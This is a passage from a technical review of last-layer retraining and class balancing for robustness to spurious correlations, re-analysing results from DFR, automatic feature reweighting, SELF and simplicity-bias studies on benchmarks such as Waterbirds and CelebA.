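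As practical advice, "optional" fits the evidence well: someone who skips balancing in the first stage and applies it in the second still gets nearly all of the benefit. The stricter claim, that skipping it costs nothing, goes beyond what three runs can establish. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is roughly

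$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}.$$

For the comparison with a balanced last layer, this gives 2.1 points on CelebA and 1.5 on CivilComments. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on each side:

| Dataset | Advantage of balanced features | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.1 to 1.7 |
| CelebA | 2.6 | 2.1 | −3.3 to 8.5 |
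| CivilComments | 2.0 | 1.5 | −2.2 to 6.2 |
| MultiNLI | 0.0 | 0.9 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the data are compatible with a modest benefit from balanced features, no benefit, or slight harm. Averaged over the two datasets, the advantage is 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is suggestive but not distinguishable from zero. The experiment does rule out a benefit close to the size of the last-layer effect.

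These standard errors reflect variation between training runs but not sampling error in the test set, which was the same for every run. If blond men remained the worst group on CelebA, the 2.6-point gap amounts to fewer than five of their 180 test photographs. A researcher would need many more runs, about 16 of each kind, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.6 points, assuming the runs varied as much as they did here.

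The gap could also be real, and the earlier DFR experiments suggest why. Izmailov and colleagues found that class-upsampled features did slightly worse than ERM features on both datasets after a group-balanced refit. With a class-balanced refit, the order is reversed. Noise could easily explain both results, but balanced training might instead leave the spurious feature a little weaker, which would help only when the refit has no group labels to correct for it. LaBonte and colleagues did not measure how strongly their networks represented gender or identity, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

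### Why Waterbirds and MultiNLI add little

The Waterbirds comparison is the most precise of the four, but it doesn't show how unbalanced features perform when the spurious correlation persists in the second stage. The held-out images come from the validation set, where the background is unrelated to the class. Retraining the last layer on them raised worst-group accuracy from 72.4% to 87.5% before any class balancing, and class balancing added only 4.8 points. Because equal classes also mean equal groups in this set, the scores of 92.3% and 92.6% are in effect another DFR comparison.

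LaBonte and colleagues write on the poster for the 2023 paper that the performance of last-layer retraining is "largely due to class-balancing". That is right for CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds about three quarters of the improvement came from the change in backgrounds. Hill and colleagues also attribute the Waterbirds gain to the change in backgrounds.

MultiNLI's classes are already balanced, so all four combinations should score about the same, and they did, within 0.2 points of one another. The two entries with a balanced last layer have the same standard deviation, as do the two complete networks, so LaBonte and colleagues may have reported the same runs twice. The claim that balancing is optional therefore depends on CelebA and CivilComments, with three runs per combination on each.

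### Other ways of balancing the two stages

LaBonte and colleagues compared unbalanced ERM with only one kind of balanced ERM, upsampling, which was probably not the best kind. Subsetting works better for complete networks on CelebA, for instance, and might also have produced better features.

Hill and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a larger version of the experiment. In each of the two stages, they used upsampling, subsetting, upweighting or no balancing, and they tested all 16 combinations on each dataset. For comparison, they also trained complete networks with each option on all the data, including the part they otherwise held out. On Waterbirds, they took the held-out images from the training set, which removes the advantage of the validation backgrounds. They again ran each combination with three seeds.

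Without class balancing in either stage, retraining the last layer never clearly improved on ERM. When the second stage was class-balanced, by any of the three methods, retraining could match the best class-balanced complete network, even if the first stage had been balanced badly or not at all. The clearest case was upweighting on CelebA, where the complete network did very poorly but retraining its last layer with class balancing brought it to within one standard deviation of the best balanced network, which had used subsetting. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50.

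Three combinations beat every complete network by at least one standard deviation:

| Dataset | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Subsetting | Upweighting |
| CivilComments | Upsampling | Subsetting |
| CivilComments | Upweighting | Upsampling |

All three winners used class balancing in both stages, but this is only weak evidence for balanced features. Nine of the 12 combinations with a balanced second stage also have a balanced first stage. If the winners were picked at random from these 12, all three would have balanced first stages about 40% of the time.

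The follow-up is broader than the original test but no more precise. Hill and colleagues report the results in plots and treat scores within one standard deviation as equivalent, so a real two-point difference could still go unnoticed.

The method of balancing seems to matter much less in the second stage than in the first. Starting from balanced features, LaBonte and colleagues compared upsampling with subsetting for the last layer:

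| Balancing in the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| Subsetting | 92.1 ± 0.9 | 74.6 ± 2.0 | 80.2 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 1.3 |

The scores never differ by more than a point, although subsetting discards about two thirds of the held-out images on CelebA. Hill and colleagues attribute this stability to the second stage fitting only a linear layer on fixed features. Repetition alone did little harm here, and there was no sign of a collapse. Over 100 epochs on the CelebA held-out set, upsampling would show the new layer each blond photograph about 325 times, nearly five times as often as in 20 epochs of class-balanced ERM.

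Refitting the last layer also shrinks differences in worst-group accuracy that class balancing did not cause. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically splits the training data into two parts, one rich in examples that contradict the spurious correlation, and penalises networks for doing better on one part than on the other. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of four variants of this method ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before the last layer was refitted. Afterwards, it ranged from 90.3% to 91.6%, and the variant that had been second best was last. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3.

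These experiments used a group-balanced refit, so they share DFR's main limitation as evidence about class-balanced retraining. Wang and colleagues ran their main method with ten seeds. Ten runs per combination in the two-by-two experiment would have reduced the standard error on CelebA from 2.1 points to about 1.2.

### The inference to large language models

LaBonte and colleagues believe that users of expensive models pretrained without class balancing, such as large language models, could get the benefits of class balancing on a new task by retraining only the last layer instead of training a new model.

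The two-by-two experiment did not test retraining only the last layer of a language model, where the features come from pretraining alone. In all four combinations, the whole network trained on the task, with class labels, for at least ten epochs before the last layer was replaced. Even the "unbalanced features" had therefore already adapted to hair colour or toxic comments, using data in natural proportions.

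Every image network started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and every text network from the same pretrained BERT, which is tiny by the standards of current language models. The experiment therefore compares two ways of fine-tuning a small pretrained model, and its result applies most directly to a model already fine-tuned on the task without class balancing.

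## Class balancing as partial group balancing

In the two-by-two test, the second stage used validation data that the first stage did not see. A team with one fixed dataset would have to hold that data out of the first stage. To test whether this is worthwhile, LaBonte and colleagues split each training set at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, upsampling the classes in both stages. They compared this with a class-upsampled network trained on all the data without last-layer retraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

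| Dataset | Whole network on 100% | Whole network on 95%, last layer on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 72.4 ± 3.5 |
| CelebA | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 74.1 ± 2.1 |
| CivilComments | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |

Accuracy rose by 7.8 points on CelebA and 20.5 on CivilComments, although the whole network had trained on less data. LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data, labels or tuning. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell. They also describe a gain on Waterbirds, and elsewhere report 77.4% for the best of four splits, but the 5% split shows no gain. Five per cent of Waterbirds is only about 240 images, including roughly nine landbirds on water and three waterbirds on land.

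The gains are puzzling because a random split gives both parts the same group imbalance. Blond men make up about 0.9% of each part of CelebA, so a last layer fitted to the smaller part should rely on gender much as the original one did. LaBonte and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

### Neural collapse and maximum margins

Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class can shrink towards the class average during long training. The largest group dominates that average, so the original last layer would separate the classes by what is typical of the majority. Held-out examples do not collapse this way. Logistic regression on them slowly approaches the largest-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples, and under some conditions this boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

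To test the first half of this idea, they tracked

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ the covariance of the features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ the pseudo-inverse. Under neural collapse this number goes to zero. It did not do so on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

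The second half of the hypothesis also failed. The new last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Hill and colleagues rejected the hypothesis and turned to the make-up of the held-out data.

### Varying the group balance of both stages

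Hill and colleagues next varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the classes equal by subsetting and the total amount of data in each stage constant, so only the group balance varied. The networks without last-layer retraining also received the held-out data. A held-out ratio of 1 corresponds to DFR.

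Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When the held-out ratio was lower, retraining lowered accuracy. A Swin-Tiny showed the same pattern on the two image datasets. Two-stage training therefore does not generally remove a bias that both stages share.

Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and of retraining, which average 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.74 on CelebA, above 0.99 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. They give one coefficient for each held-out ratio, so each presumably covers the five training ratios. If so, the high values mean that retrained networks did better when the first stage also had better group balance. This suggests that the first stage still matters after retraining, but a correlation does not show how much.

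Hill and colleagues stated the claim more cautiously in their later paper. In a 2025 workshop paper, they reported correlations above 0.99 on CelebA and described performance as "almost completely determined" by the change in group balance. In the longer paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, they called group balance the "primary" reason.

Equal group sizes are not always the best target either. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite other work showing that the best mix for this dataset over-represents the majority groups.

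### The free lunch reconsidered

Better group balance cannot explain the free lunch. Both stages upsampled the classes on random samples of the same data, so each group made up about the same share of the draws in both. Hill and colleagues point out that the difference came from the comparison network, which the collapse under class upsampling had degraded on CelebA and CivilComments.

Most of the gain disappears when the comparison is with better class-balanced networks. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues reached 74.1% on CelebA with subsetting, the same as the free-lunch score, and 77.6% on CivilComments with mixture balancing, compared with a free-lunch score of 80.7%. They did this without retraining the last layer. The comparison is rough because the CelebA networks had different designs and the CivilComments networks trained for different lengths of time. But Hill and colleagues also report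 in their workshop paper that the best class-balanced ERM nearly matched the best class-balanced retraining on all four datasets.

Retraining can therefore help by fitting the last layer to data with better group balance, or by replacing a last layer that long training has made worse. Hill and colleagues credit class-balanced retraining's success mainly to implicit group balancing. In the free-lunch experiment, where both stages balanced the classes, retraining could help only by replacing a last layer that long training had made worse.

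Their grid of 16 combinations is an example of the second way, since class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced complete network even after a badly balanced first stage. This is compatible with an appendix caption that seems to contradict it. According to the caption, average accuracy after retraining hardly depends on how the first stage balanced the classes, while worst-group accuracy "differs substantially". The first finding concerns what class-balanced retraining can achieve, whereas the grid also includes retraining without class balancing. The results also vary by dataset.

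On CelebA, the only combination that clearly beat every complete network began with subsetting. Subsetting was also the best way to train a complete network, so a good first stage may still have helped. On CivilComments, by contrast, the two winning combinations began with upsampling and upweighting, the methods that cause the collapse, which suggests that the features survived the collapse.

On Waterbirds, no combination clearly beat the best complete network. The held-out set was 20% of the training set and had only about 11 waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, every retrained network did worse than ERM, so the claim of recovery does not hold there.

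### How class balancing changes group shares

Class balancing can improve group balance without group labels because every group lies within a class. Suppose group $(y,s)$ has $n_{y,s}$ examples and its class has $n_y$. Class balancing gives each of the $K$ classes a share of $1/K$ and divides that share among the groups in their original proportions:

$$q_{y,s} = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{n_{y,s}}{n_y}.$$

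Applied to the training sets with two classes, the formula gives these shares, where equal groups would have 25% each:

| Dataset | Group | Original share (%) | After class balancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | non-blond women | 44.0 | 25.9 |
| | non-blond men | 41.1 | 24.1 |
| | blond women | 14.1 | 47.1 |
| | blond men | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, no identity | 55.1 | 31.1 |
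| | non-toxic, identity | 33.6 | 18.9 |
| | toxic, no identity | 4.7 | 20.9 |
| | toxic, identity | 6.6 | 29.1 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 73.0 | 47.5 |
| | landbirds on water | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| | waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| | waterbirds on water | 22.0 | 47.5 |

Class balancing brings CivilComments close to equal groups. In CelebA, it more than triples the share of blond men, but they still have about a ninth of an equal share. In Waterbirds, it increases one small group and shrinks the other by the same amount, so their combined share stays at 5%. MultiNLI doesn't change because its classes are already equal, so entailments with a negation word remain at 0.7%, compared with an equal share of 16.7%.

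Class balancing leaves the strength of the spurious correlation unchanged, if we measure it by the odds ratio

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{q_{1,1}\,q_{0,0}}{q_{1,0}\,q_{0,1}}.$$

The first index is the class, with 1 for the smaller class. The second is the spurious feature, with 1 for the value that usually occurs with the smaller class. For CelebA, the ratio is the odds of being blond among women divided by the odds among men. Class balancing multiplies both groups in a class by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Group balancing sets it to 1.

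In the training sets, the odds ratio is 359 for Waterbirds, 15.4 for CelebA and 2.3 for CivilComments. Most of the group imbalance in CivilComments comes from unequal class sizes, and class balancing removes that part. In CelebA and Waterbirds, much of it comes from the spurious correlation, which class balancing cannot remove.

Exact class balance is not necessarily best for the last layer, either. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives optimal loss weights for last-layer retraining and finds that the usual ratio of class sizes is not optimal when there are few examples relative to the number of features. Its alternative weights account for the effective dimension of the features, and they did better on image tasks across several datasets and imbalance ratios.

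### Where class-balanced retraining matches DFR

LaBonte and colleagues compared class-balanced retraining with their own version of DFR, using the same features and held-out data for both. The scores below are worst-group accuracies in per cent. The odds ratios come from the validation sets, half of which served as the held-out data. For MultiNLI, the ratio compares contradictions with the other two classes.

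| Dataset | Odds ratio | Class-balanced retraining | DFR | DFR's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | −0.2 |
| CivilComments | 2.3 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MultiNLI | 7.7 | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 6.1 |
| CelebA | 15.3 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 13.3 |

Class-balanced retraining trails DFR by more when class balancing leaves a stronger correlation behind. The gap is within the noise on CivilComments but more than seven times its standard error on CelebA. On average over the four datasets, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for retraining without class balancing.

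Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways. A more direct test is to change the group shares within a single dataset.

### Removing worst-group data from the held-out set

LaBonte and colleagues started from a small group-balanced held-out set and replaced part of the worst group with examples of the same class from another group. This kept the classes equal in size and the total number of examples the same. For CelebA, the full set had 92 images from each of the four groups. With 25% of the worst-group data, it had 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and 92 images in each non-blond group. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where two groups did similarly badly, they varied the amount of data from both.

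The features came from ERM without class balancing. The top row gives the networks' worst-group accuracy before retraining, again in per cent.

| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
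| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

The CelebA results fit the group-share account well. With 12.5% of the worst-group data, the held-out set has 11 or 12 blond men among 368 images, about 3%, which is nearly the share that class balancing alone produces. Accuracy was 72.0%, close to the 71.1% that class-balanced retraining reached from unbalanced features with all 9,934 held-out images. The low share of blond men therefore seems to lower the accuracy of class-balanced retraining on CelebA much more than a lack of data does.

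CivilComments fits this explanation less well. Accuracy was 75.3% even when the set contained hardly any toxic comments that mention an identity, and making the groups equal added less than a point. Almost all of the gain came from balancing the classes. Class-balanced retraining might have done well on this dataset even with far less equal group shares.

A shortage of worst-group data also does not by itself explain why class-balanced retraining trails DFR by six points on MultiNLI, where scores stayed within a point of the original network however much of that data was used. On Waterbirds, the sets with less than 20% of the worst-group data contained fewer than ten worst-group images, too few for consistent results.

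LaBonte and colleagues write that the first 25% of worst-group data brings an average of 67% of the gain over ERM. In their detailed figures, the average is 56% with that much data and reaches 67% only with 37.5%. The average also includes MultiNLI, where the whole gain was 0.9 points, well within the noise.

### Automatic feature reweighting

A trained network provides a clue to the missing group labels, because it tends to do worst on held-out examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, used this clue to go beyond class balancing. They train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set, then run it once on the other 20% and record the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that it gives to the correct class of each example. The weight of example $i$ in the second stage is

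$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\alpha \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\alpha \hat{p}_j}}, \qquad \beta_y = \frac{1}{n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the size of class $y$ in the held-out set and $\alpha \geq 0$ is a constant. The last layer starts from its old weights $\hat{w}$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \lVert w - \hat{w} \rVert_2^2.$$

The penalty keeps the new weights $w$ from moving too far from the old ones.

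With $\alpha = 0$, only $\beta_y$ remains, and the method reduces to class upweighting in the last layer. A larger $\alpha$ shifts weight to the examples the network gets wrong. At $\alpha = 4.4$, an example with a probability of 0.10 for its correct class gets about 50 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 0.99.

On Waterbirds, this setting gave landbirds on land 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each group of waterbirds 31%. The odds ratio fell from 359 in the training set to about 1.5, so the method, unlike class balancing, greatly weakened the spurious correlation.

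The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious feature is which of two collections an image comes from.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 4.4 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 | 56.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 59.8 |

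The method came within four points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA. Most of the ERM and DFR scores come from other papers, and the CivilComments scores use a different grouping of identities from the one in the experiments above. The Waterbirds result is notable because the held-out images came from the training set, so the method did not benefit from the validation set's balanced backgrounds.

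These scores still depend on group labels, because Qiu and colleagues chose $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they instead trained for a fixed 100 steps without the penalty and tried four values of $\alpha$, worst-group accuracy was highest with $\alpha = 4$ on Waterbirds (84.4%) and $\alpha = 2$ on CelebA (81.1%). It fell to 61.0% on CelebA with $\alpha = 8$, and was 72.3% on Waterbirds with $\alpha = 1$, no better than ERM. But a few labels may be enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, tuning with five labelled validation examples gave nearly the full improvement, while DFR trained on the same five did worse than ERM.

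On CelebA, no value of $\alpha$ came close to balancing the groups. Blond women are the second-worst group and far outnumber blond men, so misclassified women receive much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first-stage predictions and the class labels, but it also failed to balance the groups. With weights based on true group labels, retraining on the same held-out data reached 86%. The predictions and class labels apparently do not contain enough information to separate the groups on this dataset.

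### Selective last-layer finetuning

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) uses a few of the held-out examples instead of weighting all of them. LaBonte and colleagues choose 20, 100 or 500 examples and continue training the existing last layer on them, with class balancing. They tested several selection rules, including one that picks the examples with the highest loss and one that picks those on which the final network and an earlier checkpoint disagree most. The disagreement rule requires class labels only for the examples it picks.

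A simple model shows why disagreement should pick out minority groups. Suppose both networks compute the same core feature $c$ and spurious feature $a$, and differ only in that one of them shifts an amount $\delta$ of weight from $a$ to $c$. Their outputs then differ by

$$|\delta|\,|c - a|.$$

In a majority group, $c$ and $a$ have the same sign, so they partly cancel in the difference. In a minority group they have opposite signs, so the difference is larger. This is true whichever of the two networks relies more on the spurious feature, which is useful on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training and the earlier checkpoint may be less biased.

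| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data, class-balanced | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| SELF, highest loss | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
| SELF, disagreement with earlier checkpoint | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
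| DFR | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

Selection by disagreement came within about three points of DFR on all four datasets. Hill and colleagues count SELF among the methods that work by improving group balance, but LaBonte and colleagues' measurements only partly support this. On CelebA, blond men made up 2% of the examples selected by disagreement, compared with 1% of the held-out set. Random selection also scored 80.2% on CelebA, though its scores varied widely between runs. Some of the gain may come from continuing to train the old last layer instead of starting with a new one, or from tuning. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for SELF but did not tune class-balanced retraining.

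Selecting more examples from the worst group could even be harmful. On CivilComments, 51% of the highest-loss examples were toxic comments that mention an identity, yet worst-group accuracy was only 62.7%. The last layer classified only 0.4% of the selected comments correctly, even after training on them. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that a network cannot fit such examples without changing its features.

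## Where features learned without balancing fall short

Retraining the last layer works only if the features already contain the information the classifier needs. Balanced and unbalanced features did about equally well in the two-by-two test, but both kinds were good on those datasets. On other data, ERM can fail to learn a core feature, or learn it in a form that a linear layer cannot separate from a spurious one. Very rare classes can also become hard to tell apart. Class balancing during feature learning could plausibly prevent this problem with rare classes, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent the other two.

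### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme. They define a feature as simple if a decision boundary with few straight pieces can achieve the best accuracy possible using that feature.

One artificial dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the class perfectly. On the first feature, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Networks trained on this dataset used only the first feature.

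The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Shah and colleagues tested which half a trained network relied on by randomly swapping one half at a time between test images. Shuffling the photographs left the score at a perfect 1.00, while shuffling the digits lowered it to about 0.5, no better than chance.

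Simplicity bias persisted even when the simple feature was less reliable than the others. In another version of the artificial data, the first feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a single threshold on it could classify at most 95% of them correctly. The other 49 features still predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the first. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and shows that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer.

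These tests show which features a network's predictions depend on, but a network can compute a feature that its last layer doesn't use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird's class. The networks did poorly on ordinary Waterbirds images but correctly classified 94% of birds on grey backgrounds. Researchers have to refit the last layer to find out whether a core feature is missing.

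### How a spurious feature slows the learning of a core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, did this throughout training. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A core function of some entries determines the class, and a simpler spurious function of other entries agrees with the class in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. In one version, both functions are parities (products of entries), which are much harder to learn when they involve more entries. The two classes are equal in size, so class balancing would change nothing.

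Researchers trained small networks on a continuous supply of new examples and counted the epochs until the predictions closely followed the core function. A spurious feature had little effect on this number until $\lambda$ reached about 0.8, and then it rose steeply. Even spurious features almost as complex as the core feature delayed learning. But with $\lambda = 0.99$, the networks still eventually learned the core function perfectly.

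A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature. Its best strategy is to give probability $\lambda$ to the class that this feature indicates. How strongly an example pushes the network to learn something new depends on the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. This is $1-\lambda$ for the examples on which the spurious feature is right, and $\lambda$ for the others. The average is

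$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

With no spurious correlation, a network that has learned nothing gives each class a probability of one half, so the average is $1/2$. Dividing the first number by the second gives the factor by which the spurious feature weakens the signal for learning the core feature:

$$4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

| Share of examples on which the spurious feature is right | Remaining signal for the core feature |
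|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

With unlimited data, a weak signal only delays learning, but a network trained on a fixed set may first fit the examples in some other way. When Qiu, Kuang and Goel limited the parity data to 20,000 examples, many networks never learned the core function well.

Network size also matters. Neurons that had learned the spurious feature mostly continued to encode it, so a small network may have too few neurons left for the core feature. Consistent with this, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that on another artificial dataset, reliance on spurious features grew as the task became more complex and shrank as the network became larger.

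The benchmark results look better partly because the networks started from pretrained weights. In Qiu, Kuang and Goel's image experiments, pretrained networks were far less sensitive to the strength and complexity of the spurious feature than networks trained from random weights.

### Why class weights cannot replace a missing group

When a spurious feature predicts the class perfectly, some groups have no examples. Class balancing only changes how much the existing examples count, so it can't make up for the missing groups. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature can also bring the loss on every training example close to zero, whatever the class weights, so balancing doesn't push it to learn other features.

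Group balancing during feature learning has the same limitation, because it also needs at least one example of each group. Missing combinations require either new data or a pretrained model that already computes the core feature.

However, a network can sometimes learn the core feature even when a group is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all blond men from the feature-learning data for CelebA and still reached 89.0% after refitting the last layer. The remaining data contained both blond and non-blond women, so the network could not classify everyone by gender and had to learn about hair. In the Waterbirds version of this test, the background predicted the class perfectly, but the pretrained network already had good features for birds.

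When every group has some examples, class balancing can change how useful the spurious feature is, and sometimes makes it more useful. In Waterbirds, the background matches the class for 95% of the training images both before and after class balancing, so the calculation above gives a remaining signal of about 19% either way. In CelebA, only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so before balancing, "not blond" is the better guess for both men and women. After class balancing, blond women make up about 65% of the weight on women. Guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is then right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the same class for everyone.

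Class balancing therefore makes a network more likely to learn gender early in training, which is a reason to doubt that it helps the network learn the core feature. The resulting features are not necessarily worse, however. At 71%, the spurious feature is still below the level at which Qiu, Kuang and Goel saw a large delay, and class-upsampled features scored only about a point lower than ERM features on CelebA after DFR.

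Finding the rare groups automatically is also difficult when the core and spurious features are about equally hard to learn. Methods such as Just Train Twice, which rely on a network's early mistakes, work best if the network learns the spurious feature first. On two harder datasets, Qiu, Kuang and Goel compared the examples that such methods selected with the true minority group. The overlap (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either) never reached one half. Retraining with more weight on the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy.

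*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, just because those groups are more complex for the network.

### Neurons that respond to both lesion and patch

A network can also learn a core feature but mix it with a spurious one. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found little mixing on the usual benchmarks. They took networks trained on CelebA and refitted the last layer twice, first to predict hair colour and then to predict gender. The first refit gave large weights to 149 neurons and the second to 134, with only 12 in common. On Waterbirds, the numbers were 135 and 72, with 6 in common. A new last layer can therefore reduce the influence of the spurious feature without losing much of the core feature.

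Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found more troublesome neurons in a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in medical images. In the training set, 46% of the 14,445 benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, while none of the 1,914 malignant images do. Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing, then trained a ResNet-50 by ERM and applied DFR.

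| Group | ERM (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Heat maps of the image regions that activate individual neurons showed that some neurons responded to the lesion and others to the patch or the edge of the image. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero, which removed many of the neurons that responded to the patch or edge. But some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear layer can only raise or lower the weight of such a neuron as a whole, although it may be able to use other neurons to cancel the response to the patch.

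The heat maps show a few examples, but not how many neurons were mixed or how much those neurons affected accuracy. Le and colleagues also warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

Much of the problem seems to have been class imbalance. ERM recognised about 65% of malignant lesions whether or not the image had a patch, so the patch does not seem to explain its low accuracy on that class. The training set has 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the refit used equal numbers of each. This change in class balance alone should raise accuracy on malignant images and lower it on benign ones, as happened in the two groups without patches. Class-balanced retraining might have achieved much of the gain.

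After DFR, patches made both classes easier to recognise, which is odd for a misleading feature. One possible reason is that the patches on malignant images were pasted in, and the new last layer learned to tell them from real ones. If so, the 98.6% in the last row overstates how well the network would do on real malignant lesions with patches.

Class balancing during feature learning would probably not have separated the mixed neurons. It would give malignant images more weight, but patches would still appear only on benign ones. The absence of a patch would become a stronger sign of malignancy, because class balancing would raise the share of malignant images among training images without a patch from about 20% to about 65%.

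### Features from earlier layers

Information can also disappear on its way through the network. An early layer may compute something useful that later layers discard because the training task does not need it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore refit a linear classifier on features from all layers:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 by ERM on the unbalanced training data.
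2. Freeze the network, join the features from all its layers into one long list, and fit a linear classifier to them on group-balanced data. A penalty pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weights, $s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert_2$, and keep those with the highest scores.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the selected features, again with group-balanced data.

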